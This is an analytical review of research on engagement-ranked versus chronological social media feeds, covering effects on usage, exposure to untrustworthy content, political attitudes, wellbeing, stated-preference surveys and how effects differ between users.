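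Kalra takes the fall in use as a sign that people value personalisation. This is another inference from revealed preference, and it has the weakness identified in Kleinberg and colleagues' two-system model, because people would also spend less time on a feed that had become less tempting. The 35% drop could reflect users losing something they wanted, escaping something they didn't, or both. TipTop's heaviest viewers of hateful posts also reported spending more time on other apps, so some of the time saved was still spent on a screen.

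### Whether people come back

Retention, or whether people keep returning over weeks or months, is a somewhat better sign of what they want than time spent, because someone who loses an evening to an app can reconsider before opening it the next day. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they had kept some users on a chronological feed for months or years, and that these users spent less time on the platform and returned substantially less often.

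That is probably right, since it fits the public results. But the published figures the review cites for chronological feeds measure minutes and posts, not return visits, so outsiders can't tell how much retention fell. The tests also didn't compare pure engagement ranking with pure chronological order. The ranked feeds included many terms besides predicted engagement, and the chronological ones usually kept some quality filters and variety rules.

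Ranking by predicted engagement alone doesn't seem to be the best way to keep users. Facebook once removed some quality measures, mainly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group.

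These two tests suggest that platforms can keep their users without showing them junk. They also weaken the case for chronological order, because a company that wants to keep its users already has a reason to correct some of the faults of engagement ranking, provided it runs tests long enough to detect them.

High retention doesn't show that people have the feed that suits them best. In the two-system model, people keep coming back to a feed that leaves them only slightly better off than no feed. Some people may also return out of habit, without deciding to, which makes retention even weaker evidence of welfare.

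### What people saw

Switching to a chronological feed changes the mix of posts, and not always in the direction that critics of ranking would expect. The Center for Social Media and Politics gives these figures for the 2020 experiment:

| Kind of content | Average share of the feed | Change in the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political, Facebook | 13.5% | Up 15.2% |
| Political, Instagram | 5.3% | Up 4.8% |
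| From untrustworthy sources, Facebook | 2.6% | Up 68.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources, Instagram | 1.3% | Up 22.1% |
| Uncivil, Facebook | 3.2% | Down 43% |
| Uncivil, Instagram | 1.6% | No decrease |

The changes are relative, so if untrustworthy sources made up 2.6% of the ranked feed, they made up about 4.4% of the chronological one. People also spent less time looking at the chronological feed. If Facebook users saw posts at the same rate as before, they saw about a third more untrustworthy content in total, less than half as much uncivil content, and slightly less political content. The chronological feed also showed them more content from politically moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences.

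Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to save the first 100 posts that participants would see in each of X's two feeds, ranked and chronological. News organisations accounted for 11% of posts in the ranked feed and 27% in the chronological one. Political activists accounted for 27% of the ranked feed and 22% of the chronological one, and entertainment accounts for 52% and 42%. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3%.

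Wang and colleagues found a similar drop in news: 0.9% of posts linked to news sites in the ranked week, compared with 3.3% in the chronological week. Contrary to their expectations, the ranked feed favoured less extreme outlets and ones less aligned with the user's politics. This is compatible with Gauthier's results because Wang's measures cover only links to news sites. A feed that replaced partisan newspapers with partisan activists could score as more moderate.

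### The dispute over Facebook's election measures

The increase in untrustworthy content on Facebook has been the most disputed result, because Meta changed the ranked feed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues didn't report these changes. Readers of their paper could easily conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation, when the experiment had tested the ranking partly with these temporary changes in place.

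Bagchi and colleagues used separate Facebook data to estimate the size of the problem. The share of news article views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election and stayed lower until early March 2021. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so a little over half of it fell within that period.

Defenders of the experiment can point out that the original paper said its results might have been different against another ranking system. This only partly answers the complaint, because readers had no way of knowing that the ranking changed partway through. A better defence is that the emergency measures seem too small to explain the whole result. Suppose the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts and the ranked feed about 59. Without the measures, the ranked feed would have contained about 78 if they had cut its number by 24% for the entire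 experiment, or about 68 if they applied only from election day. In both cases it would still have contained fewer untrustworthy posts than the chronological feed, though the gap would be much smaller in the first.

This correction is rough. Bagchi's team counted links to outlets with poor factual ratings, while Guess and colleagues counted any post by a source with two or more reports of misinformation. The exact start dates of most of the 63 changes are not public. Election rumours may also have surged as the measures took effect, in which case the 24% understates their effect.

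Even Facebook's ordinary ranking penalises poor-quality sources, so the experiment can't show what predicted engagement does by itself. Cunningham and colleagues make this point about Twitter's long-running test too, in which people with chronological feeds saw about 8% more posts that Twitter classed as marginally abusive. Workshop participants had often found that the posts with the highest predicted engagement were of lower quality, especially in politics and health. Engagement prediction could favour bad posts even while a platform's complete ranking system shows fewer of them than a chronological feed does.

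Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knew researchers were studying its feed could improve the ranking during the study and so alter the comparison, because platforms don't register ranking changes the way academics register their plans in advance. They don't show that Meta did this. The risk also applies to experiments that don't involve the company, since X could have changed its ranking in the summer of 2023 without telling Gauthier's team.

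### Political attitudes

The chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram changed what people saw but had no significant effect on issue polarisation, affective polarisation (how much people dislike the other party), political knowledge or the other main attitudes. The same project also tested removing reshared posts from the Facebook feed and showing fewer posts from like-minded sources. Neither change measurably affected polarisation, though people without reshared posts knew less about the news.

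The emergency measures are unlikely to have hidden a large effect. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports another experiment from the same election that cut content from untrustworthy sources in people's feeds by about 70% and found no measurable effect on many outcomes chosen in advance. So a temporary 24% reduction in such content in the comparison feed probably didn't matter much either, at least for attitudes.

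Natalie Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said the null results might have arisen because three months was too short, because people have other sources of information, or because the platforms had already been around for years. Gauthier and colleagues take up the last explanation. If ranking has a lasting effect on people when they first meet it, turning it off years later may change nothing, and researchers who only test turning it off would wrongly conclude that it never had an effect.

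Their results on X fit this idea. Among people who had been using the chronological Following feed, being switched to the ranked For You feed moved a combined index of political views by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (p = 0.004). Of those switched to For You, 25% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, against 20% of those who stayed on Following. In the same two groups, 41% and 33% respectively had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Those switched to For You also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans care about, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with little sign of change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to be sure about differences between groups.

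Turning ranking off did not reverse the shift. The estimate for the combined index was 0.02 SD in a conservative direction, which is precise enough to rule out a reversal close to 0.12 SD. This asymmetry is much better supported than the one for engagement.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain this. Of those who turned ranking on, 12% followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The increase was clearest for accounts of conservative activists. Followed accounts also appear in the chronological Following tab. After the experiment, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of participants who had spent the seven weeks on For You. Ranking therefore continues to affect what people see after they turn it off.

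The mechanism is convincing, but the experiment doesn't prove it. A direct test would turn ranking on for some people and later turn it off again, but nobody in this study experienced both changes. The people who switched to the ranked feed were also unusual, because they had previously chosen the chronological one. Twitter researchers estimated in 2022 that between 1% and 10% of users opt out of the ranked feed. Those who had done so in Gauthier's sample were older, better educated and more interested in hard news than the rest. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways that a survey doesn't measure, such as how much they like to be in control.

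TipTop does not fit this explanation well. Its users rarely follow one another, so they have no list of followed accounts that would keep the new feed similar to the old one. Yet Kalra's survey found no difference in political attitudes between people with personalised and unpersonalised feeds, and could rule out differences as small as five percentage points. Attitudes may persist once formed, whoever people follow. Users with the unpersonalised feed saw 27% fewer hateful posts but were 18% more likely to share each one they saw, which also suggests that their tastes had stayed the same.

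The results from Meta and X conflict less than they appear to. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on partisanship or affective polarisation, whether they turned ranking on or off. Opinions on current events did shift, but people may be less settled on those. The two experiments also tested different rankings under different owners, and X's favoured one side. A ranking that promoted activists on both sides might have pushed people apart, or left the average opinion unchanged.

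Because of this asymmetry, offering existing users a chronological tab may do little to undo whatever political influence ranking has had. New users who start on a chronological feed might end up following different accounts, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Satisfaction and wellbeing

There is less evidence on how people feel about their feeds than on how long they use them. The main findings of the Facebook and Instagram experiment concern behaviour, content and politics. Wang and colleagues, however, asked people to rate their satisfaction with X on a five-point scale. The average was 3.21 after the ranked week and 3.23 after the chronological week, which is no real difference, even though people saw hundreds more posts in the ranked week.

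People were most satisfied in the first week (3.38), when they could use both tabs freely, and 43% of them did use both. Having the choice may matter more than which feed people get, but because this week came first for everyone, satisfaction may have fallen later just because participants grew tired of X or of the study. Two-thirds of the posts they saw that week were outside both tabs, in places like profile pages, so switching the main feed changed only part of what they saw on X.

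Gauthier and colleagues found that neither turning ranking on nor turning it off had a significant effect on wellbeing. Turning it on lowered wellbeing by an estimated 0.03 SD (p = 0.34), and turning it off lowered it by 0.01 SD (p = 0.63). The margin of error implied by the first result runs from a small benefit to a loss of about 0.10 SD. That rules out a large effect on the average user over seven weeks, but not a modest one.

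Companies' own tests suggest that ranking changes have modest effects at most. According to Cunningham and colleagues, such changes typically shift broad measures such as wellbeing and polarisation by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. When Facebook gave more weight to exchanges between friends in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%, but a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between those who had the change and those who had gone six months without it. When Instagram hid like counts, people reported 2% less negative social comparison, but there was no effect on general wellbeing.

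Such small effects are hard to study from outside the platforms. If life satisfaction on a ten-point scale has an SD of 2 across people, an effect of 0.05 SD is a tenth of a point. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 6,300 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Gauthier and colleagues had about 600 in each group when they turned ranking on. They adjusted for people's earlier answers, which improves precision, but not enough to detect such a small effect reliably.

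An effect of a tenth of a point would be trivial for one person but might matter across a billion people. It could also be the average of no change for most people and a larger change for a few. Workshop participants disagreed about how often this happens. Some said they frequently saw large differences by country, age or amount of use, while others said most ranking changes affected everyone in about the same proportion.

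### When the recommender learns from the experiment

Most of these experiments treat ranking as a fixed system that researchers can turn on or off. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* shows why that can be wrong, using the campaign of sleep reminders that increased late-night viewing on a Chinese short-video platform. In the spring of 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a random group of users, the platform raised these videos' scores between 1am and 5am until one had appeared in the user's feed.

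About 18% of the treated users got a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. Late-night use across the whole treated group was nearly 15% higher during the campaign week, and total use was 2% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

The researchers argue that the ranking system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, and that it began recommending more entertainment after learning from those users' responses to the reminders. As evidence, they found that the kinds of video that tended to appear alongside celebrity content before the campaign increased the most afterwards.

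Some details fit less well. Videos about games gained more than celebrity videos. Treated users also watched more at night, which alone could shift the mix if people prefer different videos then. Users watched a slightly larger share of what the system recommended in almost every category, which could mean better matching or just more appetite for videos. Still, a single reminder that worked only as a message would be unlikely to have an effect two months later, so the system probably learned something.

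After an experiment with a chronological feed, the ranked feed a user returns to may differ from the one they left. Weeks of chronological use could provide data on which posts the user likes when ranking hasn't selected them. If so, a short break from ranking might make the ranked feed more engaging afterwards, which could be good or bad for the user.

### What happens when everyone switches

Each of these experiments changed the feed for only a small share of a platform's users. That is the right way to learn how a chronological feed affects one person on a ranked platform. It doesn't show what would happen if a law or a company's decision moved everyone to a chronological feed at once, because the posts would change too.

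An experiment that switches only one user to a chronological feed can't show how other accounts would change their posting if everyone switched. Suppose a user follows 50 accounts, of which 49 post twice a day and one posts 20 times. In a chronological feed, the busy account supplies 20 of 118 posts, or 17%. On a ranked platform, the other 49 have little reason to copy it, since ranking can hold back repeated posts by one author, as X's does. If everyone moves to chronological feeds, posting more often becomes the easiest way to be seen. If all 50 accounts then posted 20 times a day, the user would face 1,000 posts a day, compared with the 118 recorded in an experiment that switched only this user.

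The error could also go the other way. If ranking rewards angry posts, people who want an audience learn to write them, and those posts reach users of chronological feeds too. Abolishing ranking might then lead people to write fewer angry posts, a benefit that an experiment on individuals can't detect. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, which asked Twitter users to rate individual posts, raises this as a limitation of Guess and colleagues' null result. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that social media often violate the assumptions behind randomised trials, especially when the outcome concerns society as a whole. A standard trial assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else, but on a social network it usually does.

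People have also built up their lists of friends, groups and pages while ranking sorted the posts for them. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* says of the Facebook experiment that someone who has joined dozens of groups because Facebook normally hides most of the groups' posts will find a chronological feed unbearable at first. Given a year, they might leave most of the groups and like the result. Three months may not be long enough, particularly for people who know the old feed is coming back.

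Use of the platform would change as well. One person who spends 20% less time on Facebook hardly affects their friends. If everyone did, people would post less and get fewer replies, giving their friends less reason to visit, so the total fall might be larger than 20%. It might also be smaller, because someone who is switched to a chronological feed alone misses posts that their friends on the ranked feed are talking about. People might also move to an app that still ranks, as some of TipTop's users did, unless the same rule applied to every app.

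The long-running platform tests that Cunningham and colleagues describe also measured effects only on the people whose feeds changed, not on those who write the posts or on the users' friends. A company could better measure these wider effects by switching an entire country, or a cluster of people who mostly follow one another, to a chronological feed and comparing it with similar countries or clusters. Without such experiments, claims about a fully chronological platform have to rely on simulations and on what people remember of feeds before ranking.

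## Surveys that ask users about the posts they were shown

Time spent on a feed rises with anything that holds attention, so it can't show whether people wanted what they saw. Suppose someone watches a cooking video and a video of a street fight for forty seconds each, but wants more of the first and none of the second. Measured by viewing time, the two videos are equally successful. Asking users about each post reveals the difference, and also which kinds of post a ranking system gets wrong. The answers are stated preferences, meaning what people say they want rather than what a company infers from their behaviour.

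Researchers can also mix posts from two feeds and have the same person rate them all. People's opinions about algorithms are less likely to affect their answers this way than when they are asked which feed they like better.

### Ratings of posts on Twitter

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli and her colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 about posts they were shown. A browser extension collected the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm had selected for each person and hid them from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order, without adverts.

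For each post, users rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed and how much the post made them feel each emotion. They also said whether they wanted to see posts like it when they used Twitter. If a post was political, they judged its leaning and whether its author was hostile to the other side, and said how they now felt about each side. The table shows the difference between the algorithm's posts and the chronological ones in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean higher values for the algorithm's posts.

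| Outcome | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The posts chosen by the algorithm were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 SD. They left readers feeling worse about the other side (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08 SD). In the 2023 preprint, 62% of the algorithm's political posts expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%.

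Someone can be angry at news of a miscarriage of justice and still be glad to have read it, so the question about wanting such posts is more important, and the differences there are small. If a "yes" scores 1, "indifferent" 0 and "no" −1, and we assume that answers have an SD of 0.8, the algorithm's overall advantage is equivalent to one post in twenty moving from "indifferent" to "yes". Its disadvantage on political posts is equivalent to about one in seven moving from "yes" to "indifferent".

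That is a poor result for a system with so much data about each user, compared with a feed that only sorts by time. But the chronological feed is harder to beat than it seems, because it contains only posts from accounts the user chose to follow. The algorithm presumably did better on posts that weren't political, since it came out ahead overall.

Milli and colleagues predicted that the algorithm's posts would make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because companies test whether a ranking brings users back. Readers did feel happier, by 0.12 SD, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. The results supported the other four main predictions.

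The language model GPT-4 judged the posts much as readers did, so the differences in tone probably don't come only from readers misjudging authors. However, the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national election survey, and the study recorded reactions to single posts in one sitting. The Facebook election experiment found no effect on dislike of the other party over three months, so the immediate change in feeling may not last.

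### Re-ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to simulate a different feed. They ranked the twenty or so posts each person had rated, with "yes" first, then "indifferent", then "no", and kept the top ten. They broke ties at random.

The simulated feed, made up of posts users said they wanted, contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's selection. Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. The fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The two feeds did not differ significantly in how their posts made readers feel about either side.

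A small change in how ties were broken removed much of this problem. Ties are common because there are only three possible answers. If someone says "yes" to six posts and "indifferent" to eight, for example, the ranking has to fill its remaining four places from those eight. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of posts without hostility to the other side, hostile posts became much rarer and the reader's own side gained no extra prominence. A platform could therefore limit hostility without overruling any clear preference, at least in a pool this small.

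The simulation can't show that people would be more satisfied with such a feed, because it picked posts they had already said they wanted. A working system would have to predict those answers for posts that nobody has rated. It would also choose from far more than twenty posts. The algorithm had already picked about half of the twenty used in the simulation, and civil posts from the other side, which readers might have welcomed, may have been scarce.

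The narrowing isn't inevitable either. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with work on Facebook by Amanda Agan and others, in which ranking by stated preference showed people fewer posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. People may favour their own racial or religious group by reflex, which they would correct on reflection, but favour their own political group as a considered choice.

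### Some behaviour agrees with what people say

The gap between what people say and what they do depends on which behaviour a company counts. In autumn 2024, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American X users about their basic values, such as tradition and caring for others (*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts these users followed. The researchers compared each person's ranking of 19 values with the ranking implied by the posts, using a correlation that is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

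Posts from followed accounts matched people's own values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Within those same posts, the values that X's algorithm promoted had a slight negative correlation with people's own values (−0.15). The comparison excluded posts from strangers, so they can't explain the mismatch. The negative correlation was much stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

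Posts that participants liked or reposted tended to fit their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the party and the action. For replies there was almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply to argue, and X has long weighted a predicted reply much more heavily than a predicted like. Some of the mismatch could therefore come from X's choice of weights rather than from a general conflict between behaviour and reflection. In that case X could reduce it without surveying anyone, though a lower weight on replies would also demote conversations between friends.

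The evidence on replies is limited. The analysis of people's own engagement covers 961 actions by 149 participants, and only 6.8% of engagement actions were replies, which suggests about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say that their explanation still needs a causal test. People also may not want to read about the things they value. For example, someone who cares about nature may not want a feed full of posts about felled forests.

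### Feeds that people build or describe

Two other studies from 2026 let people shape whole feeds. In one, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 fifteen real Facebook posts and asked them to build an ideal news feed. Participants' feeds overlapped less with a feed ranked by total reactions, comments and shares than random selections from the same posts did (a difference of 0.67 SD, p = 0.01). So participants tended to move popular posts down or discard them, rather than ignore popularity. The posts they put at the top came from more trustworthy sources.

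This doesn't show that young people's actual feeds are worse than random. The engagement feed was the same for everyone, whereas a real platform would have personalised it. Participants also chose for one of three invented people, such as a curious 18-year-old with no settled politics. Kim and colleagues did this to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers, but people may choose worthier reading for someone else than they would want for themselves.

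The study also included only people whose behaviour had already differed from their stated preferences. In the screening, people spent a minute with a mock feed of eight posts, then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted. Anyone who engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind no more than one coin was counted as having a gap. An even split would be 1.25 coins per post, so giving one coin is weak evidence that someone wanted to avoid that kind. The test found a gap in 34 of 38 people, but this may be due as much to its loose threshold as to a real difference between what people wanted and what they did.

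Unlike the simulated Twitter feed, these feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement feed. The researchers had deliberately included posts from both sides, and many participants were trying to be fair on someone else's behalf. Asking "what should this person see?" may produce more balance than asking "what do you want to see?" If so, a company that ranks by stated preference could make its feed broader or narrower by changing the question.

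Four participants produced something close to the engagement feed. Two of them deliberately thought like a company trying to keep its users. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources to trust. Asking them about their preferences would not solve that problem.

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can describe the feed they want. Each of 400 participants typed a short description, and a language model used it to build a feed of posts from the social network Bluesky. A chatbot then interviewed half of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the tone of its posts. The other half wrote a second description using a list of things to consider.

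Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview, 29% preferred the one built from their first description, and 23% had no preference. They liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the other feed. Written instructions alone made no clear difference, with 33% preferring the second feed and 28% the first. The study compared interview feeds with feeds built from people's own unaided descriptions, so it doesn't show how interview feeds would compare with engagement ranking or chronological order. Participants may also have guessed which feed they had put more work into.

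People who had been interviewed gave lower ratings to posts selected using their first description than people who hadn't, probably because they had become clearer about what they wanted. Many adopted the chatbot's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them. Popowski and colleagues conclude that people often form preferences during such interviews instead of recalling ones they already had. Some who preferred their first feed found the interview feed repetitive, so a feed can be poor even when it is based on a careful description of good posts.

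### Survey answers in a live ranking system

Meta already uses survey answers to rank Facebook's Feed. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested a new survey question on a large video feed, asking users how likely they were to come back for similar posts. The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, along with answers from separate surveys about whether a video matched the user's interests and whether it was worth their time.

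They then tried to predict who would come back to watch videos the next day. A model that used people's past behaviour, the content and other background data was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, while adding the answer to "Was this video worth your time?" instead left it at 78%.

To use the question in ranking, the researchers trained a model to estimate the probability, p, that a user would say they were likely to return for more videos like a given one. The system adds a fixed bonus to the video's score if p is above 0.76 and subtracts an amount proportional to the shortfall if p is below 0.38. Between those values, the score doesn't change. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 and the penalty is half the shortfall. A video with p = 0.80 gains 0.1, and one with p = 0.18 loses 0.5 × (0.38 − 0.18) = 0.1. The model's inputs include the system's existing engagement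 predictions, so the ranking still uses behaviour to predict users' answers.

A 14-day experiment on live users produced these changes, with 95% margins of error:

| Measure | Change (%) |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 ± 0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169 ± 0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 ± 0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 ± 0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 ± 1.3 |

Someone who opens the app ten times a day would open it about one extra time a year. The falls in reports and "not interested" feedback are larger and probably matter more to users, since they suggest that people saw fewer posts they objected to. Two weeks may be too short to see the full effect on return visits. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, reports that a ranking change takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily users. If sessions follow the same curve,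 a 14-day test would capture about 28% of the effect, and the eventual rise in sessions would be about 0.11%.

The bigger problem is that Bakhshi and colleagues measured success by whether people returned. They designed their question to predict return, judged it by how well it did so, and counted extra sessions as a benefit of the new ranking. Someone who wishes they could stop watching could truthfully answer "very likely". The question about whether a video was worth the user's time is closer to a considered judgement, and it is the one that didn't help to predict return. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't establish long-term value to users.

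Several other platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models of post-level survey answers was associated with long-term retention, but that other models were not. The results depended on the wording of the questions and on how the company defined retention. If a company keeps only the questions whose answers predict that users will return, the stated preferences it collects will agree with its commercial interests. *Dear Algo* (2026) describes a newer tool, a feature of Meta's app Threads that lets users write requests for what they want in their feed. The paper's main measure of what happened afterwards is also one of return, the change in the number of sessions.

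### Whether reflection deserves priority

Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over surveys, for good reasons. People can say they want long articles without spending twenty minutes reading one, so they can ask for a feed they would never use. They may also give answers that make them look good. A company that took such answers literally could fill its app with worthy material and lose its users to a worse app. Behaviour also gives evidence about every post a person sees, whereas surveys cover a tiny share of posts and miss everyone who doesn't respond.

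However, a click is a reaction to a post the company has already chosen to show, not a choice among all the posts a person might have seen. Clicks also don't record whether someone wishes a post had never appeared. In Meta's data, people's survey answers about returning predicted what they did the next day better than their past behaviour alone did. That is hard to explain if people answer carelessly or only to make a good impression, although it supports only this question, not surveys in general.

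Social desirability bias also doesn't seem to fully explain the Twitter results. People who wanted to look fair-minded would have rejected posts attacking either side, but Milli's participants mostly rejected those attacking their own.

People can enjoy posts they feel they ought to regret, so even honest reflection doesn't necessarily show what they want. The same objection applies to the two-system model. In the Bluesky interviews, people also became harder to please after thinking about what they wanted. If each round of reflection changes the answer, a platform has no obvious point at which to stop asking and treat the result as what the user really wants.

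Stated preferences probably deserve the most weight when people would give the same answer again after living with the result. A good test would give people the feed they asked for, leave it in place for a month or two, and then ask whether they wanted to keep it. None of these studies did that. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that came closer. For two months, people answered weekly surveys while using an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed, or one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable, but the researchers, not the users, had designed it.

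## Studies of how effects differ from user to user

A feed can have no average effect on users' wellbeing and still harm some of them badly. If 90% of users gain 0.05 standard deviations (SD) of wellbeing and the other 10% lose 0.45 SD, the average effect is 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.45 = 0. An experiment that compares group averages should then find no effect, however many people take part. The field experiments don't rule this out. Gauthier and colleagues' results on X are compatible with an average loss of about 0.10 SD from turning ranking on. If nine users in ten felt no effect, the remaining tenth could have lost 1 SD each.

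Joseph Bak-Coleman, who studies collective behaviour, made this argument against Meta in The Conversation's *The thousands of vulnerable people harmed by Facebook and Instagram are lost* (2021). He imagined that Instagram gives affirmation and contact to the majority who are already doing well, while a lonely or depressed minority see the same posts and feel worse. Tiny average effects in surveys would then be compatible with the distress that parents and journalists describe. He added that rating scales hide the worst cases. On a scale from one to five, a person might answer one after a minor break-up or when they urgently need help, so someone who already scores one can get much worse without their score changing.

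The argument shows that an average effect of zero doesn't rule out serious harm, but not that any harm exists. A zero average could also include a small group whom the feed helps a great deal, such as people with a rare illness who have found each other. Bak-Coleman was writing about social media as a whole, not about ranking.

### Why the harmed minority is hard to find

The usual reply is that effects found in subgroups after the fact often fail to replicate. If a feed affects nobody and researchers test 20 separate subgroups at the standard 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will appear to be affected. In 1988, investigators in ISIS-2, a large trial of aspirin after heart attacks, illustrated the problem by dividing patients by star sign. Aspirin saved lives overall but seemed to slightly harm people born under Gemini or Libra.

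According to *Cognitive phenotypes of risk and resilience for the relationship between social media*, researchers have investigated many demographic moderators "to little effect". These moderators are traits, such as age or sex, that might change how social media affects a user.

Researchers could instead look for harm without knowing who is vulnerable, by checking whether wellbeing becomes more spread out among a feed's users. This should happen if the feed helps some people and hurts others. In the opening example, however, the standard deviation would rise by only about 1%, assuming that harm is unrelated to how people felt before. Detecting that reliably would take roughly 60,000 people in each group, a study that a platform could easily run but hardly anyone else could.

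Researchers can look for subgroups more safely by naming them in advance, or by having software search for them in one part of the data and then checking the result in another. Both methods need a lot of data, which the largest study of individual differences on a social network had.

### Extra engagement on Twitter

Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, analysed an experiment on 4.9 million people who tweeted between 2 and 17 September 2021. For a random third of them, Twitter multiplied the ranking score of all their tweets in other people's feeds by 16. That could lift a tweet from 300th place to 100th, for example, but not usually to the top. Users couldn't see how many people had viewed their tweets, so they would mainly have noticed more likes, retweets and replies. The researchers measured how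 long everyone spent on Twitter in the two weeks after the boost ended.

Boosted users received 724 engagements on average, compared with 269 for the others. They later spent about six minutes more on Twitter over two weeks, an increase of 1%. But the median was eight in both groups, so most of the extra engagements must have gone to a small number of accounts.

Dividing six minutes by the 456 extra engagements gives less than one second of use per engagement. The paper's main estimate of the average effect is about ten times as large, at 8.4 seconds. The two figures can differ this much because the first is an average over engagements and the second is an average over users. Suppose half of users get 10 extra engagements and stay 20 minutes longer, while the other half, who have popular accounts, get 1,000 and stay 10 minutes longer. The first half stay 2 minutes longer per engagement and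 the second half 0.01 minutes, so the average across users is about one minute. Dividing all the extra minutes by all the extra engagements gives less than two seconds, because the popular accounts received nearly all the engagements.

To estimate effects for different kinds of user, the researchers had to allow for both differences, in how much extra engagement people got and in how they responded to it. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without an extra like. An "individual" effect here is therefore a prediction for people with the same characteristics. The method has three steps:

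1. Models use data from before the experiment, such as followers, tweets, active days and country, to predict how long each user will spend on Twitter and how much engagement they will get, with and without the boost.
2. The researchers subtract these predictions from what happened. This leaves the time and engagement that a user's characteristics don't explain.
3. They use the random assignment to work out how much of the leftover time is due to leftover engagement, and fit a formula that predicts this effect from the user's characteristics.

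They trained the first-step models on one part of the data and applied them to another, so that accidental patterns in the first part wouldn't carry over. The method is called doubly robust because its final estimate can still be correct if only one of its two key inputs is wrong.

| Position among users | Extra time over two weeks per engagement |
|---|---|
| 25th percentile | −0.16 minutes |
| Median | 0.11 minutes |
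| Average | 0.14 minutes (8.4 seconds) |
| 75th percentile | 0.37 minutes |
| Threshold for the top 1% | 2.12 minutes |
| Average within the top 1% | 2.36 minutes |

The effect at the threshold for the top 1% of users is about 19 times the median. The model also predicts that at least a quarter of users would spend less time on Twitter after an extra engagement.

These figures don't scale in proportion to the number of engagements. If each of the 456 extra engagements had added 8.4 seconds, boosted users would have spent more than an hour longer on Twitter, but they spent only six minutes longer. The estimates apply better to a user who gets one more like than usual than to one whose tweet goes viral.

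### Who responded most

The most responsive 1% of users were active on Twitter less often than everyone else, averaging 10.2 days out of 14 compared with 11.8. They also had older accounts (a median of about five and a half years, against just over three and a half) and slightly more followers. Mummalaneni and colleagues describe them as longstanding users who no longer visit regularly. This fits Anderson and Wood's finding that likes affect occasional posters more than habitual ones, and it is some evidence against the idea of a user who compulsively seeks likes.

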